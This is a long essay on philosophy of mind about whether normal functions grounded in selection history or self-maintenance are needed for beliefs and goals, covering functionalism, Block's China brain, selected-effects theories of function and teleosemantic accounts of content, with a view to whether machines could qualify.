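# Normal function and machine minds: whether selection history can ground beliefs and goals in artificial systems, and what environment that would take

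## Why some theories of mind ask what a system's processing is for

Some philosophers accept the teleological constraint, the requirement that a system has beliefs and goals only if its information processing has a normal function. A normal function is what the processing is supposed to do, and facts about the system and its history determine it, whatever anyone says about it. The usual model is the heart, which is supposed to pump blood and is defective if it stops. The constraint gives philosophers who accept it a reason to doubt that computers have beliefs or goals.

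The dispute starts from the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by crediting them with mental states, which philosophers call mental attribution. For example, we might say that Amelia went to the kitchen because she wanted water and thought there was a tap there. A belief is a state in which someone takes the world to be a certain way. A goal, which the literature more often calls a desire, is a state that moves someone to make the world a certain way. Both have content, meaning what they are about, and this content determines the conditions under which a belief is true or a desire is satisfied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a theory of content has to explain why a thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and not about the sun shining or about nothing.

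People also attribute beliefs and goals to things that may have no mind. They say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold or that a chess program "wants" to control the centre of the board. According to interpretationism, such talk is true of anything whose behaviour it explains well. On the theories below, its truth also depends on what goes on inside the system.

### Functionalism

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* describes functionalism as the most widely accepted theory of what mental states are, and explains it by comparing mousetraps with diamonds. A mousetrap can be a spring and a bar, or glue, or poison, as long as it can catch or kill mice. A diamond has to be carbon in a particular lattice, so cubic zirconia would not be diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. Functionalists think that mental states are like mousetraps. On their view, a state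 is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause.

The stock example is pain. In the simplified account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Some kind of neural activity may play this role in humans, but on this account an android could be in pain too if something quite different played the same role in it.

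This gave functionalists an advantage over two older schools. Behaviorists tried to define mental states by dispositions to behave, but how a mental state affects behavior depends on the person's other mental states. Someone who expects rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, which seems to rule out minds in creatures whose brains differ from ours. Functionalists accepted inner states without requiring them to be made of a particular material.

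Early functionalists, especially Hilary Putnam, stated the theory in terms of Turing machines, which are idealized computers. Such a machine is completely specified by a table whose entries have the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it emits output O and goes into state S′". In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime yields a Coke and leaves the state unchanged, while a nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to its second state. In the second state, a nickel yields a Coke, a dime yields a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. The first state could crudely be called a desire for a dime and the second a desire for a nickel. Block grants that no functionalist would say this of a Coke machine, but the simplest machine version of the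 theory makes the same kind of claim about human beings, with a vastly larger table.

Later versions replaced the table with a definition that the philosopher David Lewis built on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. One takes a psychological theory, replaces every mental term in it with a variable, and asserts that something fills each place. Block's toy theory is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the cry "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The definition of pain that results is:

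x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both F₂ and the cry "Ouch", F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x is in F₁.

With the words "pain" and "worry" removed, all that remains is a pattern of causes and effects, connected to the world only at its inputs and outputs.

### The complaint that functionalism is too liberal

Block observed that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "Ouch" and two internal states that fit the toy definition, and that the machine would feel no pain. A richer theory would be harder to satisfy, and functionalists expect that anything satisfying a good enough one would have the mental states it describes. Block disagreed. He called a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it withholds them from things that have them. Functionalists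 had accused behaviorists of liberalism and identity theorists of chauvinism. Block argued that functionalism is itself too liberal, and that any repair would make it chauvinist.

Block's best-known case uses the population of China to control an artificial body that looks human but has no brain. The body is connected by two-way radio to a billion people, each of whom has the trivial task of carrying out one entry in the table that describes you. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. When a certain letter is showing and a certain signal arrives from the body's sense organs, one person sends a certain signal to the body's motor nerves and changes the letter. For an hour, the system has your functional organization, even if little happens in that time, because fitting the table depends on what the system would do in any state, given any input. If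 functionalism is true, this system has the mental states you have. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt that it has any.

Critics objected that such a system would run far too slowly. Block saw no reason why speed should matter, since we might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversation we could follow only through time-lapse photography. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports another objection, from Paul and Patricia Churchland, that an adequate model of a mind would need at least ten to the power of 30 million little agents. The case is still possible in principle, which is all Block needs for a counterexample. But the size of the number weakens the intuition he relies on, because nobody can picture a crowd that large or has much basis for a confident verdict about it.

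Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases, with swarms of bees in mind, by stipulating that nothing capable of pain can have parts that are also capable of it. Block replied with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships to imitate the behaviour of our elementary particles. A traveller who ate food made from this matter would in a few years consist mostly of spaceships and their crews, but would surely go on thinking and feeling as before. So the problem with the Chinese system cannot simply be that its parts have minds.

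Block also argued that because his imagined systems are designed to mimic us, their design best explains their winces, which are therefore poor evidence of pain. This argument bears on any machine that engineers build to reproduce human behaviour. It removes a reason for attributing a mind to the machine, but does not show that the machine lacks one.

The case is also stronger for some mental states than for others, since Block's doubt was chiefly about felt experience. Whether a system has beliefs and goals is a separate question from whether it has felt experience, and some philosophers accept functionalism about beliefs and goals but reject it about experience. The teleological constraint is used here as a condition on beliefs and goals, and a machine might satisfy it without being conscious.

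Some philosophers do not regard liberalism as a fault. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, identifies a system's cognitive properties with a certain type of input-output property, whatever happens in between. A standard test for views like his is Blockhead, a human body with a computer in place of its brain. The computer runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. It looks up the current state of the senses in the open sheet, which lists the motor response and the number of the sheet to open next. Mainstream functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, because it has the wrong internal wiring, but input-output functionalists say it has one. If they are right, Block's cases are not a problem, and the constraint loses one of its main motives.

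### Function as a job

Other philosophers accepted Block's complaint and looked for its source in the word "function". Machine functionalism uses the word in its mathematical sense. One function maps a Turing machine's current state and input to its output, and another maps them to its next state. Such a mapping has no purpose, and some mapping describes whatever the system does. Biologists use the word in a different sense, which *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) glosses as an item's "job, office, or role", which the item may perform well or badly. A heart pumps blood and also sends out pressure waves, but only pumping is its job. On many accounts, this is because selection preserved hearts for pumping.

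Elliott Sober (1985), in *Panglossian functionalism and the philosophy of mind*, asked what happens if we analyse the mind in the way biologists analyse other organs and traits. He concluded that the criticisms of functionalism he examined lose their force once "function" is understood in its teleological sense rather than its Turing-machine sense. He still distrusted functionalism, however. He added that it does not come through "totally unscathed", and he named his paper after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who saw a function, perfectly performed, in everything. Among other ideas, he traced to Pangloss's influence the claim that psychological states are the states they are because of their psychological functions.

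William Lycan was a more committed advocate. In his 1987 book *Consciousness*, he described the mind as a hierarchy of components, each made up of simpler ones, and explained their capacity to represent things by their biological functions. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*, reports a later conversation in which Lycan stood by this view and gave two reasons for preferring it. The first was that purely causal versions of functionalism do not specify which of a state's many causal relations are relevant. The second concerned versions based on Robert Cummins's method, in which an analyst picks a capacity of a system and asks what each part contributes to it. This method allows so many functions that the choice among them depends on the analyst's perspective, and Lycan wanted functions that exist independently of any observer. Eric Thomson, commenting on Piccinini's post,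 thought the second reason weak. He argued that a biologist chooses whether to study photosynthesis or the whisking of rats, but her choice does not make the mechanism she finds arbitrary or unreal. Thomson is right that the mechanism is real, but Lycan still has a point, because whether a system has a mind should not depend on what an observer happens to be studying.

Teleological functionalists can now reply that although the Chinese system has the right pattern of causes and effects, its states have no function of the biological kind. No earlier arrangement of citizens and satellites did anything that explains why this one exists, and the letters in the sky do nothing to keep the system going. It exists because officials set it up to imitate a person. But the government gave the citizens jobs in the everyday sense, so teleological functionalists must explain why an assigned function does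 not count. And if a nation kept up such a network for centuries because the network's decisions helped the nation survive, the network's states would have functions after all. Anyone still sure that the network had no mind would have to conclude that their objection to Block's example never depended on the lack of a function.

A second reason to ask what processing is for is that beliefs can be false. Causes alone leave little room for error, because whatever causes a state seems to count equally as what the state is about. *Teleological Functionalism* (1997), a doctoral dissertation at the University of British Columbia, sets out the proposed remedy, which is to model misrepresentation on malfunction, so that a state is about what should have caused it, even when something else did.

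### A weak and a strong form

The weak form of the constraint is that a system has beliefs and goals only if its information processing has some normal function. Theorists who hold that the contents of mental states depend on biological functions are committed to roughly this, at least for states with content. The strong form adds that the function must serve the system's own survival or upkeep.

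Several accounts of function point towards the strong form, though they are not theories of mind. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that a part of a living system has a function if it currently helps maintain an organization that in turn produces and maintains the part. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms* defines functions as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms, chiefly survival and inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives). This second account also covers artifacts. A pacemaker contributes to its patient's survival, not its own, so if its function is a normal one, its processing passes the weak test and fails the strong one. Passing either test would still not give the pacemaker beliefs, because the constraint is necessary for a mind but not sufficient,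 and many things with normal functions have no mind.

Theorists also disagree, separately, about where functions come from. Some trace them to a history of selection. The 1997 dissertation objects that knowing what served our ancestors does not tell us what we are doing now or what we should be doing. It instead traces a part's function to what the part contributes to the working of the present system. An argument about machines therefore has to allow for both sources.

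### The argument against machine minds

With the weak form as its first premise, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system has beliefs and goals only if its information processing has a normal function.
2. Information processing has a normal function only if the system has the right history, such as one of selection, or the right organization, such as one that maintains itself.
3. Machines have neither the history nor the organization.
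4. Therefore machines have no beliefs or goals.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. In the strong form, premise 3 is easier to defend, since few machines do anything to keep themselves in existence, but premise 1 is harder, because its defenders must explain why a mind has to work for its own preservation and not merely for some purpose. Unlike the other two premises, premise 3 concerns how machines happen to be, so engineers might make it false.

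Later sections cover these claims separately. The claim that minds need normal functions is supported mainly by the account of how functions fix what a belief or desire is about, and challenged mainly by thought experiments about minds without the right history. Whether functions need a certain history or organization depends on how selection produces them and on what distinguishes a normal function from one that designers or users assign. Whether machines lack what is required depends on what training does to a system and on what its environment contains. The section on upkeep covers the strong form. The section on language models covers which beliefs and goals the constraint would let us attribute to these models if their processing does have normal functions.

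## How selection gives a part its normal function

The argument against machine minds assumes that information processing gets a normal function only from the right history or the right organization. The most widely accepted account of the right history, the selected-effects account, says that a part's normal function is something earlier parts of the same kind did that explains why parts of that kind still exist. Philosophers of biology usually credit the account to Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, who formulated it independently in the early 1980s. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, traces it to two papers that the French philosopher Edmond Goblot published in 1899 and 1900. Goblot noticed that blood cells bind oxygen, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, but that only binding oxygen counts as a function. He explained this by saying that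 the cells exist for the sake of binding oxygen and not the other two gases.

### How an effect becomes a function

According to the selected-effects account, animals today have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. This doesn't make an effect bring about its own cause, because the pumping came before the hearts it explains. Some ancestral hearts pumped better than others, and animals with the better hearts survived more often and left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts. Hearts of that design became more common because they pumped well. Today's hearts descend from them, and pumping is therefore what today's hearts are supposed to do.

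According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists who call functions normative usually mean only that a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. "Supposed to" implies no moral or practical demand here.

The thumping noise hearts make is not part of their function, because it did not help ancestral animals reproduce. A heart that moved no blood would be defective however loudly it thumped, but one that pumped well in silence would only be unusual.

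The account allows for this kind of failure because a heart's function depends on its history, not on what it can do now. A diseased heart that has lost all capacity to pump still has the function of pumping. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that accounts based only on present capacities cannot explain this. On Cummins's account, for example, something functions as a pump only if it can pump, so a heart that cannot pump does not have that function and cannot fail at it. Millikan also argues that grouping the diseased heart with typical hearts, which do pump, does not solve the problem, because this does not explain what makes it a member of the group, and in some groups the typical member fails to perform its function. Most mating displays, for example, may attract no mate, though their function is to attract one.

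### A worked example

Even a modest advantage can carry a variant through a population quickly. Suppose that one animal in a hundred has a new kind of heart, and that animals with this heart leave on average 10% more offspring than the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the population is very large and that each animal has a single parent, whose kind of heart it inherits. The odds of finding the new heart rather than the old one start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.1. After t generations:

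odds = (1/99) × 1.1ᵗ

Most of the animals have the new heart after 49 generations. After 100 generations, the odds that an animal has it have grown by a factor of about 13,800, to about 139 to 1, so more than 99% have it.

Now suppose that the new heart also makes a deeper sound, which neither helps nor harms. Every animal with the stronger pump makes the deeper sound, so the ratio of animals with the sound to animals without it also rises from 1:99 to about 139:1 in 100 generations. A biologist who saw only these frequencies could not tell which effect was responsible. With a small population, she could not be sure that either was. A variant with no advantage that starts in 1% of a finite population has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to every member by luck. A trait that spread this way would have no function on the selected-effects account.

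### Selected for, or carried along

The pumping and the sound spread equally fast, but the sound spread only because it accompanied the pumping. In the usual terminology, there was selection for pumping but not for the sound. We can tell which effect was selected for by imagining hearts with only one of the two changes. Silent hearts with the stronger pump would have spread just as fast, whereas hearts with the deeper sound and the old pump would have stayed at about 1%.

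In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy, a closed tube that contains balls of several sizes and a series of barriers with smaller and smaller holes. All the smallest balls, and no others, are green. When a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size.

Biologists usually cannot rerun evolution with a trait's effects separated to see which one selection favoured, but they have other evidence. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) point out in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that a trait tends to show signs of fine-tuning for the effect that selection favoured. For example, fossils suggest that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm. Once feathers began to help with flight, their structure changed in ways that improved flight but somewhat reduced insulation.

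García-Valdecasas and Deacon direct another objection only at what they call "bare" versions of the account, which leave out selection *for* an effect. They argue that these versions would give functions to traits that were merely carried along. Animals pass on the red colour of heart muscle together with its capacity to pump. They also pass on "silent" mutations, which alter the sequence of a gene without altering the protein it codes for. If reliable inheritance were enough, the colour and the silent mutations would have functions. The worked example supports this objection, since inheritance and frequency were the same for the pumping and the sound.

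Selection does not always identify a single function, because a part may have been selected for several effects. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which carries oxygen to the tissues. Stronger hearts spread because of all three effects. Physiologists can accept several answers, but choosing among them becomes pressing when we use functions to determine what a belief is about.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

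Larry Wright set off the modern debate with an article of 1973, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited twenty years later with decisively changing its direction. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping passes both tests for being the heart's function, but thumping fails the first because the noise doesn't explain why any animal has a heart. Wright wanted the formula to cover artifacts as well as organs, so he didn't specify what kind of process connects a thing's effect with its presence.

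In *Wright on functions*, Boorse (1976) gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. He imagined a scientist who has built a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The escape of gas is a consequence of the leak, and it is also why the leak is still there, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. Wright's formula therefore gives the leak the function of releasing gas, although the leak is just a fault.

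The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case that Wright later conceded. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current prevents him from letting go. By the original formula, the function of his grip is to let the current run through him. Wright responded by requiring the consequence to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it is adaptive. This excludes the man's grip, but it leaves open what makes a consequence a virtue outside natural selection. The formula also has trouble with malfunction, because its second condition seems to require that X produce Z.

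### Millikan's repair

In Millikan's definition, the "because" refers to past performance. Roughly, an item has F as a direct proper function if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F partly because of the features copied, and if it exists because they performed F. She also defines derived functions, which items get from the functions of whatever produced them. She denies that her definition is only a tidier version of Wright's formula. Wright insisted that "because X does Z" does not reduce to a claim about what things like X did in the past, and Millikan objects that he never explains how one present fact could cause another.

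The leak in the hose fails Millikan's test even though it has lasted, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and no earlier escape of gas explains how it came about. A diseased heart passes even if it cannot pump, because the pumping requirement applies to its ancestors.

Descent also explains why a defective heart counts as a heart. Resemblance is not enough, as Millikan shows with a piece of driftwood that looks exactly like an oar but is not one. Critics have suspected that this account is circular. If something is a heart because of its function, and it has that function because of the history of hearts, each seems to presuppose the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an answer from Neander and Alex Rosenberg, which is to trace a line of inheritance without mentioning functions, then divide it at the points where selection for a certain effect started and stopped. A part has the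 function only if it lies in a stretch where that selection was going on. Emu wings descend from wings used in flight, but selection for flight stopped in their line long ago, so by this procedure flying is no longer their function.

An account of function needs more than a list of past effects, because parts perform their functions only in suitable circumstances. A mouse under water does not run from a cat, but it is not defective. Theorists commonly say that a part should work under normal conditions, and Millikan rejects several meanings of "normal". Normal conditions cannot be defined as those in which the part works properly, because the account is trying to explain proper working. They cannot be the average conditions in the universe, which are close to those of empty space. They also cannot be the average conditions of mice. If someone launched every mouse except one, Amos, into outer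 space, that average would change, but what Amos is supposed to do would not. Finally, they cannot be the conditions in which mice would do best, since those would include a world without cats.

Millikan concludes that an account of an animal's normal conditions has to refer to history, at least to conditions like those in which the animal's dispositions actually helped its ancestors survive. Being under water is therefore normal for sharks but not for mice. This history determines both what a part is supposed to do and the circumstances in which it is supposed to do it. A part can therefore fail because it is defective or, even if it is sound, because its circumstances differ from those in which its ancestors succeeded.

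### What may count as selection

Natural selection works on populations over generations, but brains and behaviour also change within a single life. Philosophers disagree about whether those changes can create functions directly. Millikan's direct functions require copying, though not necessarily of genes, since words and customs can have them too. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff discusses the objection that Millikan's theory therefore misses new traits. Justin Garson's examples are behaviour that an animal learns through reward and the products of selection among neurons. Millikan's defenders can reply that evolved mechanisms produce these traits and give them derived functions.

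Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, instead drops the requirement of copying. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer reproduce more, or just last longer, than others in a population. For example, the developing brain makes more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it will keep, and those that fire in step tend to outlast their competitors. The surviving synapses aren't copied, but their activity explains why they are still there, and they can later fail to perform it. Garson argues that the reasons for accepting the selected-effects account were that it explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction, so restricting it to copied traits is arbitrary.

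The main difficulty for the generalized theory is that it gives functions to too many things. Soft stones on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but withstanding erosion is not the function of a stone's hardness. Garson replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, and that scattered stones do not form one. Neander pointed out that stones in a pile grind one another down. Garson then required each member to affect many others, and critics answered with rockfalls and rock tumblers, where stones meet that condition. He has since accepted that the theory needs substantial revision. Restoring the requirement that selected things be copied would not solve the problem either. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned.

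The generalized theory also allows one part to acquire conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to direct an animal towards food and sex, and through learning it may then acquire the function of directing the animal towards cocaine. Garson sees this as an interesting result, not a problem for the theory. He points out that natural selection can produce similar conflicts without learning, for instance when it favours aggression within a group but also favours less aggressive groups.

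Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), offers a disjunctive account, which lists several processes without trying to reduce them to one. He starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and circumstances. Such an outcome can count as a function if natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to the individual organism's survival has stabilized it. The third process requires no rivals, which sets Shea's account apart from Garson's. If a way of finding food keeps a solitary animal alive to use it again, it can have a function on Shea's account even though it has not outlasted or outbred anything.

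In each case on this list, the consequences of a system's behaviour help to explain why it keeps behaving that way. But a similar description fits Boorse's leak, so meeting it is not enough to give something a function. Shea's robustness requirement helps to rule out the leak, which lets out whatever gas is in the hose and does not reach the same outcome by different routes as circumstances change.

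The three accounts often attribute functions to the same things but differ on where those functions come from. If a rat learns to press a lever because pressing it has brought food, Millikan can trace the function of the pressing to the rat's evolved capacity to learn. For Garson and Shea, the learning itself supplies the function. This difference matters more for a machine, which has no evolved capacities that could be the source of its functions. The section on training covers whether gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, resembles any of these processes.

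### Traits that have just appeared

Any account that requires a history has to deal with the first appearance of a trait. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a type of sugar. The mutation may be keeping the bacterium alive, but on the selected-effects account it has no function until selection has acted on it. They find this counterintuitive. They prefer to define functions by contributions to an organism's goals, as *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms* does, because a new trait can contribute at once.

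A defender of selected effects can reply that the mutation's effect is useful but is not yet a function. Garson reports that Goblot had already drawn this distinction, writing that a new variation serves an end without being made for it. Suppose the bacterium's new enzyme breaks down only half the sugar that reaches it. The enzyme may be defective, or breaking down half may be what it does, and nothing in this first bacterium's history determines which. Once bacteria with more effective enzymes have left more descendants over many generations, there is a standard by which a weak enzyme falls short.

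This reply handles malfunction well, but it leaves unclear exactly when a part acquires a function. Garson requires a few rounds of selection, and in the worked example pumping better did not become a function at any particular generation. Many useful distinctions have vague boundaries, but some parts, probably including some in machines, will have too short a history of selection for us to tell whether they have functions.

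### Whether selection explains enough

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to every version of the account. They argue that natural selection is only a passive filter and does no physical work. Organisms do the work of pumping, digesting and growing, and they produce the surplus of offspring without which selection would have nothing to filter. So they think the account assumes the functioning parts it ought to explain. They add that it leads to a regress, because each heart owes its function to what earlier hearts did, and those hearts owe theirs to still earlier ones.

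On this account, ancestral hearts did the pumping, and selection explains why hearts like those became common. Similarly, the size of a sieve's holes explains why the stones underneath are small, even though the sieve does no work on the stones that fall through. The regress arises only if an effect must already be a function before selection can favour it, which the account does not assume. The first vessel that happened to squeeze blood along had a helpful effect but no function, and its descendants acquired the function because of that effect.

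García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue more convincingly that a history of selection contributes nothing to what a part is doing now. Two physically identical hearts would pump equally well whatever their ancestors had done. They propose to identify function with the work an organism continually does to counter its own decay, an idea related to the organizational accounts covered in the section on upkeep. A defender of selected effects can answer that a heart's function explains why animals have hearts, while its muscles explain how it beats. This answer is harder to accept for beliefs, because people expect a person's beliefs to help explain what she does next.

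### What a selection process must include

Despite these disagreements, the accounts suggest conditions for testing whether a process gives a part a normal function, in an organism or a machine.

1. **Variation.** There were alternatives, and they differed in their effects. Shea's appeal to survival drops this condition, so it is not strictly an appeal to selection.
2. **Selection for an effect.** One variant's effect made the process more likely to copy or keep that variant. An effect that merely accompanied the helpful one does not count.
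3. **Inheritance or persistence.** The part that now has the function exists, or still exists, because of that earlier success. If persistence is enough, some further condition has to exclude stones in a tumbler.
4. **A standard.** The process went on for long enough, and in definite enough circumstances, for there to be a difference between a part that fails and a part that is working outside its normal conditions.
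5. **Independence.** What happened settles all of this, and an observer's interests do not. If functions are also to explain how thoughts come to be about anything, the process must not itself depend on what someone thinks or intends, or the explanation will be circular.

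## How functions fix what a belief or desire is about

Teleosemantics, the family of theories according to which functions determine what mental states are about, provides the main argument for the teleological constraint. It starts from the problem that false beliefs are hard to explain if causes alone determine what beliefs are about.

### Why correlation is not enough

What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory of content cannot explain how a belief could be false. It treats mental states as signs of their causes, much as smoke is a sign of fire because the two reliably occur together. On this theory, a state represents cats if and only if the presence of a cat is what always causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. We would say she is mistaken. But a fox has now caused her state, so on the crude theory the state must mean "a cat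 or a small fox", which makes her belief true. The same happens with any other apparent mistake, because whatever causes the state becomes part of its content. Jerry Fodor, a prominent critic of teleosemantics, called this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

A state's most common cause is a poor guide to what the state represents. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) discusses vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other monkeys respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", so most of the calls would be false alarms. Such a system could easily evolve, because a false alarm wastes only a glance, while a missed eagle may kill the monkey. If missing an eagle is 100 times as bad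 as looking up for nothing, and looking up always saves the monkey, the call is worth heeding even if it is false almost 99% of the time.

### How function makes error possible

Fred Dretske modelled error on failures of function like the diseased heart's. He began with a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

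Nothing can indicate a condition that does not hold, so indication cannot be mistaken. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. If Joan's state has the function of indicating cats, it is false when a fox triggers it, and its content does not expand to include foxes.

This works only if the function is specific enough, and Dretske found a case where it seems not to be. Some ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with magnetic north, which in their habitat leads the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets have then misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the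 history of selection, since the magnets helped the bacteria find low-oxygen sediment by aligning with the magnetic field.

### Three theories of the frog

Philosophers usually test theories of content on a frog that darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things in its habitat are insects, but it will also snap at a speck of dirt. Philosophers ask whether its visual system has then misrepresented the speck.

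Millikan distinguishes the mechanism that produces a signal from the mechanism that uses it, which she calls the consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system consumes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her theory, we find the signal's content by first identifying the consumer's function, which is to feed the frog. We then look at the past occasions when ancestral prey-catching systems fed their frogs, and ask what the signal had to correspond to for them to succeed. The answer is frog food at that place and time. A signal triggered by dirt is therefore false, even if the frog's eyes and brain are working perfectly.

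Millikan also requires each signal to belong to a set in which a rule relates differences between signals to differences in the world. For example, the length and direction of part of a honey bee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before, so a signal does not need its own history.

Critics object that Millikan's theory puts too much into the content. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit, but its signal is not about them. Her interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. Infected flies are a harder case. Catching one may do the frog no good, so the theory seems to make the content "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing signals with that content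 only if it received some evidence of infection, which it does not. The reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend on the signal's producer as well as its user.

Neander bases the content of perceptual states entirely on their producer, the perceptual system. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what that system has the function of responding to by producing the state. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value as such, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. So the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, and it is true of a moving speck of dirt. The signal can still be false, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

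Neander needs a further condition, because the frog's visual system also responds to light on the retina. She points out that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the signal is about the object.

Dretske's answer to the bacteria case leads to a third verdict on the frog. In 1986 he proposed that a creature's states have definite contents only if it can learn indefinitely many new ways of detecting the same thing. Learning can then recruit a state to indicate the thing itself, because there is no fixed list of intermediate signs that the state might represent instead. If a frog's detector is innate and the frog cannot learn new ways to detect prey, its signal has no definite content on this view, and snapping at dirt is not clearly a mistake. This requirement seems too strict, since it would also deny definite content to any other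 innate perceptual system. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general condition on content, but he kept it for content that explains behaviour. The section on training discusses this narrower condition.

The choice between Millikan and Neander depends partly on what we want contents to explain. Neander's contents suit the study of vision, where scientists usually assume that the brain represents an object's surface features before anything hidden beneath them, while Millikan's are better for explaining why the frog's behaviour succeeds when it does. Beliefs seem closer to Millikan's model, because people can think about things that have never caused any of their thoughts, such as tomorrow. Neander's theory covers only perceptual states, so she needs to explain how beliefs are built from them.

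Some systems also do not divide neatly into producers and users, so Shea's theory does not require that division. It holds that an internal component can have content if it correlates with something in the environment, or mirrors its structure, and the system relies on this relation to perform its functions. This is more plausible for a brain with densely interconnected parts, though critics say it attributes representations too freely.

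### Papineau on desire and belief

The frog's signal combines something like a belief with something like a command. In people these are separate states, and a theory of content has to explain both. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* describes how Millikan does this. A belief-like state has to match the world so that its user can do its job, whereas a desire-like state guides the user, whose job is to make the world match the state.

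Papineau starts with desire, and holds that a desire's content is the result it has the function of bringing about. Amelia, who went to the kitchen for water, had a desire whose function was to get water into her body. Evolution may have favoured such a desire because water kept her ancestors alive, or learning may have favoured it because drinking rewarded her. Either way, Papineau does not think her desire is for survival. The desire has fulfilled its function once she drinks, even if her stomach is diseased and the water does her no good.

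The content of a belief is then the condition under which acting on it will satisfy the accompanying desires. In Papineau's general formula, a representation R leads to behaviour B, the purpose of the system that uses R is to achieve an end E, and R represents whatever condition C ensures that B brings about E. In Amelia's case, B is walking to the kitchen and E is getting water. Her belief is that there is a tap in the kitchen, because that condition ensures that walking there gets her water.

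But nobody acts on just one belief. Amelia must also have a belief about where the kitchen is, and her trip could fail because that belief is false. Papineau therefore applies the formula to the whole set of beliefs behind an action, then compares sets that share a member to isolate what that member contributes. But success can also depend on conditions that Amelia may have no beliefs about, such as pressure in the pipes, so the truth of all her beliefs does not guarantee it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how Papineau should amend the account.

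Other objections concern desires. Someone may want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which perhaps no one has wanted before. People also want sunny weather, though wanting it cannot bring it about. Neither desire can have a history of producing its own satisfaction. Papineau can reply that people build such desires from concepts that already have content, much as bees perform new dances. He suggests that learning gives functions to concepts like "table" and "toothpick", and that thoughts made from these concepts derive their functions from the system that combines them. The reply is plausible in outline, but nobody has worked it out in detail, and the theory needs it to explain the content of much of human thought.

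Some critics argue that evolution favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. Papineau considers a monkey that sets off towards a stream it believes to hold water. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. Its thirst is satisfied, but the belief has not done its job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Beliefs that help because they are false are harder cases. For example, an inflated opinion of their own popularity might keep someone from withdrawing from other people. Papineau says that such a belief has both this function and the function of guiding action towards whatever the person currently wants, and that only the second determines its content. Someone who relies on the belief to win $100 in a popularity contest will be disappointed if it is false. This reply is not ad hoc, since all beliefs have the action-guiding function and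 only a few have the other.

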